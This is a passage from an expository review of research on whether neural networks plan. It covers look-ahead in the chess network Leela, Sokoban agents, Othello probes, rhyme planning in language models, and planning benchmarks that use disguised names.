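Jenner and colleagues also found a path that carries this information back to the first move. Transformers pass information between squares through attention, a set of weights that control how much each square takes from every other. The researchers set one of about 1.5 million weights to zero, cutting a link from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. In more than 10 percent of the puzzles, this lowered the network's preference for the right move as much as a fall in probability from 50 to 18 percent would. Other parts of the network connect squares as a knight,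 bishop or rook would move between them. The researchers blocked the parts matching the piece that made the third move from using information about that move's destination. This did at least as much damage in 60 percent of the puzzles, while blocking the parts for other pieces had little effect.

Finally, they trained a probe, a simple formula for predicting a particular fact from a network's activations. It identified the destination of the third move correctly in 92 percent of cases. A probe trained in the same way on a copy of Leela with random parameters was correct in only 15 percent, so most of the information must come from what Leela had learned.

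A rule of thumb such as "sacrifice a knight when the king's pawns look like this" would not need separate information about what a rook could do from h4 two moves later, so these results are good evidence that Leela uses the consequences of possible moves when it acts. However, Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles, so they can't say how often it does this in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several, as a search would.

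In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and reported evidence that it considers several lines of play. Its look-ahead varies a great deal with the position.

### Solutions found and then overruled

Leela may find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In one puzzle, the choices were first queen moves, then greedy captures, then checks, all of which lost. Only the final output gave the winning knight sacrifice. The early layers' choices resemble those of a beginner following rules of thumb, and most of the network's playing strength appears in the last few layers.

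In other puzzles, the middle layers had the solution but the last layers replaced it. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Almost half ended in a forced checkmate. In about two thirds, the network gave up a forcing move for a quiet one. Another part of the network, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the correct move higher in 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles. The tests that Jenner and colleagues had used showed the look-ahead was still present, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles.

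Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favor safe play. When they shifted the activations late in the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, though the network failed 129 puzzles that it had solved before. The training target did not cause the fault, since Leela's training search put 93 percent of its effort into the right move on average when run on the forgotten puzzles. A preference for safe play, which suits most games, had apparently carried over to rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

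People under time pressure produce the practiced response first, but in Leela's forgotten puzzles the computed answer appears first and the general preference then overrides it.

### Sokoban and extra time to think

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there and the level may become impossible to solve. A common version has four boxes and four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. The boxes, targets and player can be arranged on that grid in about 24 trillion ways even without walls, and the walls differ from level to level.

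In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on levels like these by trial and error, without giving it a model of how boxes move or a search procedure. The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps activations from one move to the next, and it runs the same layers several times before each move. After a billion steps of training, the best version solved 99 percent of new levels. A large ordinary network solved 96 percent, and two networks whose designs imitate planning procedures solved 56 and 57 percent.

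Guez and colleagues also gave the network extra rounds of computation before its first move in a level, and it solved considerably more levels. A pure lookup table doesn't improve with extra time, because it returns the same entry however long it runs. The result is good evidence of calculation, though the network could also have used the time to apply more rules of thumb.

The researchers defined planning by its effects and held that a system that plans should cope with new situations, learn from modest amounts of data and benefit from time to think. They asked whether the lack of an explicit search should disqualify a network that imitated a planning process almost perfectly. For Block, imitation alone would not settle whether the network plans.

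In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for planning inside a network of the same design, which they trained for 250 million steps. They counted a system as a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. For each square of the grid, they used probes to read the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never".

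The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, so the network must have computed much of this information itself. When the researchers drew the answers as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually joined into routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network first formed an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the first would not work. Bush and colleagues could also steer the network into forming and carrying out plans of their choosing by changing its stored plans directly. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra calculation.

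In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network stored a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead and influenced them. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes moved in circles at the start, which gave it more rounds of calculation before it pushed a box, and the researchers showed that training had encouraged this. They also adapted the network to much larger levels than those it had trained on.

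Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then explained part of the mechanism. Some of the network's activations form maps of the grid, each linked to one direction. A high value on a square in the "up" map means the network will push a box up from that square. Fixed sets of parameters encode how each push changes a box's position, and use this to extend the box's route one square at a time. Obstacles get negative values, which discourage routes through them.

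Like the map-reading driver, the network does on-the-spot means-end computation, since it uses the targets and the effects of pushes to choose a route when it acts. In these experiments, "model-free" describes only the training. A network trained this way may still learn to plan, and the partial model that Taufeeque and colleagues found was learned in training.

### Bundles of partial rules

A collection of rules that each cover one feature of a situation falls between a table of whole situations and a search. In the board game Othello, a player places a disc on an empty square to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of Othello moves, with no description of the board or the rules. The network usually predicted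 legal moves, even though Othello has far too many possible games for it to memorize. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

This finding has held up in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and recovered the board layout from all of them, with up to 99 percent accuracy. But information that a probe can read may not affect the output. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a one-layer network also encodes the board, but only deeper networks use it to predict moves. The experiments that altered the activations of Leela and the Sokoban network are therefore stronger evidence than probes alone.

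Once a network has the state of an Othello board, it needs only 960 rules to find the legal moves in any position. For example, d3 is legal if it is empty, d4 holds an opponent's disc and d5 holds the player's own. There is one rule for each possible combination of empty square, direction and line length. The four central squares need no rules because they are full from the start. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches a network of 25 million parameters for individual units whose behavior can be described by a short set of rules about the board.

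Arithmetic can work in a similar way. According to Sandmann and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that networks can do arithmetic by combining many rules of thumb, without a general algorithm. To add 36 and 47, for example, one rule might narrow the answer to the eighties and another might fix its last digit as 3, and only 83 satisfies both. With such a combination of rules, no part has to represent the whole problem, whereas the dials in the network of Nanda and colleagues carry out one method that works for every sum.

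Such bundles show that wide counterfactual breadth doesn't require search. The 960 patterns cover every Othello position, including ones no game has ever reached, without any lookahead. But finding legal moves is easier than finding good ones. In Sokoban, whether a push is good may depend on a long sequence of later pushes, which rules about nearby squares will often miss.

### Searching for a fixed goal

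None of these networks is simply a table, and some contain more than one kind of mechanism.

| Network | Like a table | Like rules of thumb | Like a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition on a dial | Its answers early in training | No sign of them after training, when it uses an exact method | Nothing |
| Chess network trained on Stockfish's estimates | Possibly some openings | Probably much of its play | Not tested |
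| Leela without outside search | Possibly some openings | Early move choices and the late preference for safety | Look-ahead in difficult positions |
| Recurrent Sokoban network | No evidence | Possible in parts that researchers have not explained | Plans that it builds and revises |
| Othello network | Too many games to store | Probably its choice of legal moves | Not needed to find legal moves |

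The networks that look ahead can still fail a goal-change test. Leela's input describes the pieces and details such as castling rights, but not the winning condition. If an examiner announced that the player who gets checkmated wins, Leela would still choose the same move in the same position. Like the minimax program with fixed payoffs, it would keep pursuing the old goal. The network trained on Stockfish's estimates would fail in the same way.

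The Sokoban network is more flexible because the targets are part of its input. If an examiner moved a target at the start of a level, the network would plan a route to the new place. But its parameters encode what pushing does, so if a new rule let the player pull boxes, the network could not take advantage of it without more training. Its input also cannot specify any goal other than putting boxes on targets, so only more training could give it a different kind of goal.

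## Rhyming couplets: does a language model plan the line or improvise it?

The chess and Sokoban networks got their goals from training, whereas a language model takes much of its goal from its input. The same network will attempt a recipe or a rhyming couplet, depending on what a user asks for. It writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and at each step it computes how likely every possible next token is. To end a second line on a rhyme, it could pick the rhyming word before it starts the line and choose the other words to lead up to it. It could also start with any words that make sense and look for a rhyme only when it gets to the end. Either method could produce the same couplet, so researchers have looked inside the models to find out which one they use.

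### Reading and editing features

A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activations hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network to represent the activations with many more units, only a few of which are active at once. These units, called features, often match something people can name, such as the word "rabbit" or the state of Texas. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

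*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Its method, circuit tracing, graphs how features raise or lower one another's activity as the model produces a particular output. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

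Such a graph is only a hypothesis, because the features reproduce the model's activations imperfectly and the method doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. To test a graph, researchers edit the model while it runs. They can suppress a feature by pushing its activation below the normal level, or inject a feature found in a different text. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and injected features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample.

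### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph led back to the line break, which is itself a token. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, before Haiku wrote any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, with features for the sound and features for the subject combining at the last word.

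The researchers then suppressed the features for both words and injected a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the model's prediction for the end of the line, but only when they made the edit at the line break.

The target word "rabbit" also influenced the line several words before its end. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which in turn promoted the word "like". With the "rabbit" features suppressed, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which ends on a different rhyme and has no comparison.

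Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems and let Haiku write the whole line. Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", it normally ended the second line with "peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it described moonlight on the path of a lone white rabbit.

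The evidence that Haiku plans its lines is incomplete. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They may have missed the features for some planned words, or Haiku may not always plan. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because the company has not released the model's parameters.

### Criteria for planning

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) defines planning in a way that researchers can apply to other models. A model counts as planning if one of its features meets two conditions. First, the feature must point to a word the model has not yet written, meaning that the word ranks near the top when researchers convert the feature directly into scores for words. Second, suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one more token before the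 target word, and remove the target from the text. If the feature points to the word but matters only just before the word appears, the model counts as improvising. The researchers left some cases undecided, such as when the target was already in the prompt or when suppressing the feature reduced the output to nonsense.

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. Some of the features that led to "habit" responded to sounds, and others responded to compulsion, as in "had to grab". They combined only at the last word. The researchers' working hypothesis, for this poem only, is that the model improvised.

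They also examined 60 short programming tasks that the model had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the rest. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which Python calls item 1. While the model was choosing the comma before the sorting rule, a feature for the later "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and its program failed.

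Other cases are weaker. For a task about tetrahedral numbers, the method traced a plan for a later "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. The instructions apparently begin "Write a function to find", and a language model's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the feature at "find" can't reflect a decision about the formula. The model may still use it later as a clue.

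*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a similar two-part definition of planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for the later word. Suppose a model represents "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and removing the representation stops it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

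They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on planning only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that will say "accountant" has to write "an" first. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the largest chose "an" more than 80 percent of the time when it was correct. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activation by five helped models that had failed.

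A model could choose the article in "an accountant" without planning if it treated the phrase as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this explanation is much less plausible for sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where the models also prepare for the number. The smaller models could work out the number in such sentences but still produced "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan ahead. A model learns by predicting the next token of existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still continues with "an", so the mistake doesn't make the next word harder to predict. They think models trained on their own output may face more pressure to plan, because a badly chosen article stays in the text.

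### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in *What's the Plan?*, the widest survey of rhyming. For each of ten rhyming sounds, they collected 105 first lines and, instead of using features, averaged a model's activations at the end of most of those lines. To try to change the rhyme from one sound to another, they subtracted the first sound's average from the second's, slightly enlarged the difference, and added it at a single token at the end of a new first line. They then let the model continue. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With an edit toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

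In nearly all the models, the edited lines ended on the new sound about as often as the models normally rhymed. This shows that the models use the information at the edited token, but not that they plan. An edit at the last word of the first line has much the same effect as replacing that word with one that has a different sound. A model that improvised would also use that word when it needed a rhyme, so its rhyme would change too.

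Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the rest of the second line leads to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, leaving, for example, "And stood for years, enduring every", and asked a model to supply the missing word. All 23 models chose a word with the original sound more often than chance. When a line had been written under an edit, they chose the new sound about as often as they chose the original sound for normal lines. So the earlier words make the rhyme more likely, even in models with a billion parameters, and Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

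Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of planning in couplets by the Qwen-3 models. They gave the models 985 first lines, and the largest model rhymed about 60 percent of the time. They traced up to 100 rhymed couplets for each model and found that the larger models began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that respond to an approaching line end directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picked up the rhyming sound.

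They then suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and injected those from another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. To test whether the earlier words in the second line helped lead to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the second lines written with and without the edit, and had the edited model finish each. It produced the new rhyme equally often from both, so the earlier words written under the edit made that rhyme no more likely than the original words did.

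The two tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the second line could indicate the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, so the model could get the rhyme sound from it however the second line began. The start of the second line can therefore suggest a rhyme but make little difference when the model can get that rhyme from the first line.

Most of the model's lean toward the rhyme may also come late in the second line. Maar and colleagues traced the effect of their edits in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens. In four couplets, these heads accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the edit's effect on a word choice near the middle or end of the second line. They attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line. The model apparently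 writes toward the rhyme for the last few words, a much shorter plan than the one Lindsey and colleagues describe.

### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku's candidate rhymes at the line break, so an edit there is a stricter test of planning than an edit at the last word. Maar and colleagues report that edits at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

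In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word that a model would later write, using 1,200 couplets and models with up to 70 billion parameters from three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3). In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the word much better than probes at the start of the second line. In ordinary text, by contrast, a probe trained to predict a token eight steps ahead did no better than a baseline that used only how common each token was.

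Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use this information. They took pairs of first lines with different rhymes and copied a model's activations at one token from one line to the other, as Jenner and colleagues had done with chess positions. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the last word's activations in the early layers changed the rhyme. Around layer 30 this stopped working, and copying the line break's activations instead switched up to 63 percent of lines to the other rhyme. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the word to the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying the line break's activations had almost no effect, although probes could read the rhyme there. These models used the last word of the first line throughout.

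In most models, then, the line break may hold information about the rhyme only because the network attends to the preceding word, without anything later in the line depending on it. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since a model with 9 billion parameters uses the line break and one with 70 billion doesn't. The 63 percent comes from only five pairs of lines, and results ranged from 40 to 90 percent across pairs, but the contrast with the other two models is too large to be explained by the small sample or this variation.

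### Small models and the word "around"

The results for small models changed as the tests improved. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) at first reported that two small open models had the same planning site as Haiku, the line break. But the prompts stopped right before the rhyming word, and the edit worked only at the last token of the prompt. A July 2026 correction acknowledged that this token was not the line break. An edit that close to the output can change the next word whether or not the model plans.

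A much larger test in September, Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), used four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the prompts again stopped right before the rhyming word, and edits at a line break did not change which word the model predicted. In a further test, closer to the one on Haiku, each prompt ended at a line break and the model had to write the whole next line. Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme at that line break and injected a feature for a word with a different sound. The test produced 8,640 lines, including some generated without edits for comparison. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end stayed the same. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the prompt's "-out" rhyme.

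A simple count of rhyming lines would have hidden this. With the edit, 38 of 720 lines ended in a word that rhymed with "around", compared with 21 without it. But some lines that began with "around" also ended with it or with a word like "found". When Jacopin left out lines in which "around" appeared before the last word, only 4 rhyming lines remained with the edit, compared with 20 without it.

Jacopin also ran a test that needed no features, using two poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Jacopin copied Gemma's state at the line break, in every layer, from one poem to the other and let the model write the fourth line. Of 1,260 lines, 11 switched to the other rhyme, against 4 without the copying, a difference that chance could easily produce. The states differed between the poems, so the line break carried some information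 about the rhyme word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

Jacopin considers three explanations for not finding a plan at the line break. First, planning there may appear only in larger models, and these experiments couldn't test that. Second, the models may plan in a form that the available features don't capture. Most of the features Jacopin could find directly produce a word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a finished line. The copying test weakens this second explanation because it transferred everything at the line break, but it was limited to Gemma, the only model that rhymed reliably enough. Third, the models may improvise. An earlier version of the paper presented improvisation as a finding, but after criticism from reviewers Jacopin now says only that the tests did not recover a plan.

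### What an edited target shows

To change how a poem ended, Lindsey and colleagues changed a few features at one token, and Haiku wrote new words leading to the new ending. The "green" feature came from a different poem, yet it worked in poems about the moon, rain and bookshelves. If Haiku had relied on a table that paired each first line with a finished second line, a researcher would have had to write a new line into the table for each poem. In this respect Haiku resembles the map-reader with a stored destination more than it resembles Block's robot.

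A table with a row for every combination of first line and target word would also respond to a new target. But it would need thousands of lines for each first line that anyone might write, so the model is very unlikely to be retrieving whole lines. The result applies to the poems in which the edit worked, and it doesn't rule out a table of shorter pieces.

Making a word more likely isn't enough to produce this behavior. Jacopin's small models produced "around" at once, whereas Haiku saved "green" for the end of the line and put suitable words before it. An alternative to planning is that the "green" feature also favored words that often appear near "green", such as "meadow" and "verdant", and these led to "green" by association. Association explains "like" less well, because the word appears in comparisons of every kind. It fits better with Haiku building the line toward "rabbit".

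A model that writes toward a word may still not be pursuing a goal. Haiku normally considered "rabbit" because it rhymed with "grab it", so the word served a further purpose. After the edit, the model ended a line in "green" even though the previous line ended in "fall", so it kept a target that no longer served the rhyme. One could reply that the edit came after the model had chosen the word, and that a person whose intention had been altered in the same way might not notice either. On that view, the couplets show a model pursuing a nearby target without checking it against the purpose that led to it.

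James's criterion concerns what happens when something blocks the usual path, but most of these experiments changed the target instead. Jacopin's edits accidentally blocked the path by forcing Gemma to begin its line with "around", which it never did in 720 unedited lines. Gemma still ended on the prompt's own rhyme in 188 of 720 lines, against 220 without the edit, although Jacopin found no working plan at the line break. It could do this because the first lines were still available to it, so it could look up the rhyme as it neared the end of its line. Means-variability in rhyming therefore doesn't require a plan for the line. It may only require that the model can consult the target rhyme when it chooses the last few words.

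The words leading up to the target word may be learned phrases. Some of the features that Hanna and Ameisen traced in the largest Qwen-3 model promote a word before the model writes the phrase that ends with it, such as "night" before "in the night". When they injected such features into the openings of 100 simple children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that fitted the word, such as "had a recurring dream". These features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. The edited endings that Maar and colleagues quote, such as "sun and rain" and "golden light", are also common phrases, and "like a" often comes before the name of an animal.

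A model that wrote this way would choose a target word and then retrieve a phrase that ends in it, much as a saxophonist picks a memorized formula because it ends near the right note. The phrase would still depend on the target, but the model would not have to compose it word by word. Researchers could test this in Haiku by keeping the "rabbit" features active while preventing the model from writing a comparison. If the model still ended the line with "rabbit", it would have more than one way to reach that word. Researchers would then have to find out whether it had composed the new phrase or memorized that one too.

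## Planning puzzles with the names changed

Planning puzzles are easier to judge than rhyming couplets. A program can check whether a plan works, whereas a couplet has so many acceptable endings that it is hard to tell whether a model composed one or memorized it. Researchers can also change the words in a puzzle without changing its logic. A model that follows the rules it has just read should still be able to solve the renamed puzzle, but one that relies on having read about similar puzzles may not.

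### Six actions in two vocabularies

In Blocksworld, which AI researchers have used since the early 1970s, a hand rearranges blocks on a table. It holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In one problem, block C is on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The hand has to start by moving C to the table. If it then puts A on B, it can't put B on C without taking A off again, so it has to put B on C before it puts A on B. The whole plan takes six actions, counting each pick-up and each put-down as one.

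*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes Blocksworld and a disguised version of it. The disguised version gives each action and fact a misleading name, so the same plan reads very differently.

| Step | Blocksworld | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
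| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

A clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block "craves" the block beneath it. The model reads only that it may attack an object that has province and planet if there is harmony, and that the attack puts the object in "pain" and ends the province, planet and harmony. Another version uses random strings of letters and digits as names.

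The rules are the same under every set of names, so a solver that works only from the rules should do equally well on all of them. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solves every puzzle in each version. If a model solves the plain puzzles and fails the disguised ones, some of its success must have come from the words, perhaps from the many texts in which people stack and unstack blocks. Drew McDermott brought disguised puzzles to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on a particular subject, according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023).

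### Scores from 2023 and 2024

The main PlanBench test has 600 puzzles with three to five blocks. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave one puzzle each to 50 people, 39 found a plan that worked. The table shows how many of the 600 each model solved without seeing a worked example.

| Model | Year of test | Plain words | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
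| GPT-4 | 2023 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 329 | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 587 | 317 | 224 |

GPT-4 solved about a third of the plain puzzles and almost none of the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that it was probably matching patterns, since a model that was reasoning should solve about as many puzzles with the names changed. Another PlanBench result suggests the same thing. InstructGPT-3, an older model, solved only 41 puzzles when each came with a different puzzle and its solution as an example. It solved 467 when the example was the same puzzle with its goals in another order, where it could succeed by copying the example's plan.

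PlanBench also directly tests means-variability. Partway through a plan, the block in the hand unexpectedly ends up on top of another block, and the model has to find a new way to the goal. GPT-4 managed this in 289 of 600 cases, more often than it solved puzzles from scratch. But a model could pass every time without considering how to reach the goal, because lifting the misplaced block again always restores the earlier situation, and the model can then follow the rest of the old plan, which the prompt includes.

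In a later test, the researchers told GPT-4 what each disguised word meant. A model that could translate the words and solve a third of the plain puzzles should then solve about a third of the disguised ones. GPT-4 solved 10 percent, as Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*

The same paper tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024 and had trained to write out long working before it answers. It solved nearly all the plain puzzles and was the first model to solve many of the disguised ones, though a large gap remained. It did poorly on longer problems, solving 24 percent of 110 plain puzzles that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions each. Of 100 puzzles that had no solution, it recognized 27 as unsolvable and wrote out an impossible plan for 54. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in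 *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, found a similar gap in a puzzle about delivering packages by truck and plane, where o1-preview solved 94 percent of the plain problems and 52 percent of those with random names.

### The gap narrows

Later models do much better, and some score only slightly lower when the names are changed. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested models on 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). The models had one attempt at each task and no tools, and a program checked every plan. The disguised versions replaced all the names with random strings. The researchers have since added models from 2026.

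| Solver | Plain tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

These tasks are also too large for a table of finished plans. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, so a table with one row for each pair of start and goal would need about 250,000 rows, which a large network could hold. Ten blocks can be arranged in about 59 million ways, so the table would need about 3.5 quadrillion rows. Corrêa and colleagues' Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks.

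Researchers can read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning, which shows that it regularly recognized four of the eight kinds of disguised task from their structure alone. For example, it identified a grid with things to push as Sokoban, and it may then have drawn on what it had learned about that puzzle. It never recognized the other four kinds, yet it solved only seven fewer of those tasks when they were disguised, the same drop as in the kinds it did recognize. Recognition therefore can't explain most of its success.

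Not every recent result fits this trend. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave disguised Blocksworld puzzles to newer models without tools. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 percent and GPT-5.4 solved 33 percent. GPT-5.4's score is probably a poor measure of its ability, because the smaller, older GPT-5-mini averaged 77 percent across four planning tests, while GPT-5.4 averaged 28 percent. The gap could come from differences in how much each model reasoned before answering, or from the grading, since GPT-5-mini judged the answers and no program checked the plans.

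### Base nine and the Tower of Hanoi

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks but kept the ordinary words. One task was to add in base nine, where 36 plus 47 is 84, and another was to reason about space with the directions rotated. Like the reversed winning condition in tic-tac-toe, these changes make the practiced answer wrong. The models did substantially worse than on the ordinary versions, although they usually did better than chance. GPT-4 usually answered simple questions that checked whether it understood the new convention, yet it still did worse on the task, so misunderstanding can't account for the whole gap. These models are three years old, and the scores do not describe current ones.

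*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, tested models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly. The direct-answer models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both kinds scored zero on the largest, which the researchers took as a sign of a fundamental limitation.

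The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the failures came partly from output limits and unsolvable puzzles. Its acknowledgments credit Claude Opus with most of the writing. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At ten tokens a move, the full list would exceed 300,000 tokens, far more than many models could write in one answer. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat for three, yet the tests counted every model as failing them. The reply added that a long solution need not be a hard one, since the moves in the Tower of Hanoi follow a simple rule.

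These objections weaken the result on the largest puzzles but don't refute it. The list for ten disks has 1,023 moves, which would fit in about 10,000 tokens, so a failure there would need another explanation. A model, like a person, might know the rule but lose its place while applying it a thousand times. The reply therefore recommended testing knowledge of the method separately from the ability to carry out every step. Later models have written longer plans without error. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 produced a working plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator puzzle.

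### What a disguise leaves open

A drop in performance on disguised puzzles is weaker evidence of retrieval than it may seem, because people also find them harder. In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon reported that people took up to 16 times as long to solve some disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi as others, although the underlying puzzle was the same. People can plan, but having to remember that "attack" needs "province" and "planet" leaves them less attention for planning. Something similar may happen to models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning for the disguised tasks than for the plain ones.

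Solving disguised puzzles doesn't prove that a model worked out the plan from scratch, either. Putting all the blocks on the table and then building each tower from the bottom up solves every Blocksworld puzzle that has a solution. Corrêa and colleagues found that the Gemini models often did this. The method is much like the mirror recipe in reversed tic-tac-toe. A model that has learned it can follow it under any names, as long as it can tell which action plays which role.

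Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, looked for the limits of such a routine by counting steps. In their basic puzzles, the goal is a single tower made from blocks that lie buried in separate stacks. The shortest plan has

2 × (number of blocks on top of the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

actions, because the hand needs two actions to clear away each covering block and two to place each goal block after the bottom one, which stays where it is. If three goal blocks lie under 4, 2 and 5 others, the shortest plan has 22 + 4 = 26 actions. Gemini 3 Pro found plans of the shortest length for puzzles with over 100 goal blocks, while LAMA, a conventional planner, ran into trouble at about 25. When the researchers rewrote the puzzles as abstract graphs with no mention of blocks, Gemini still found shortest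 plans, though it began to fail occasionally at about 90 goal blocks.

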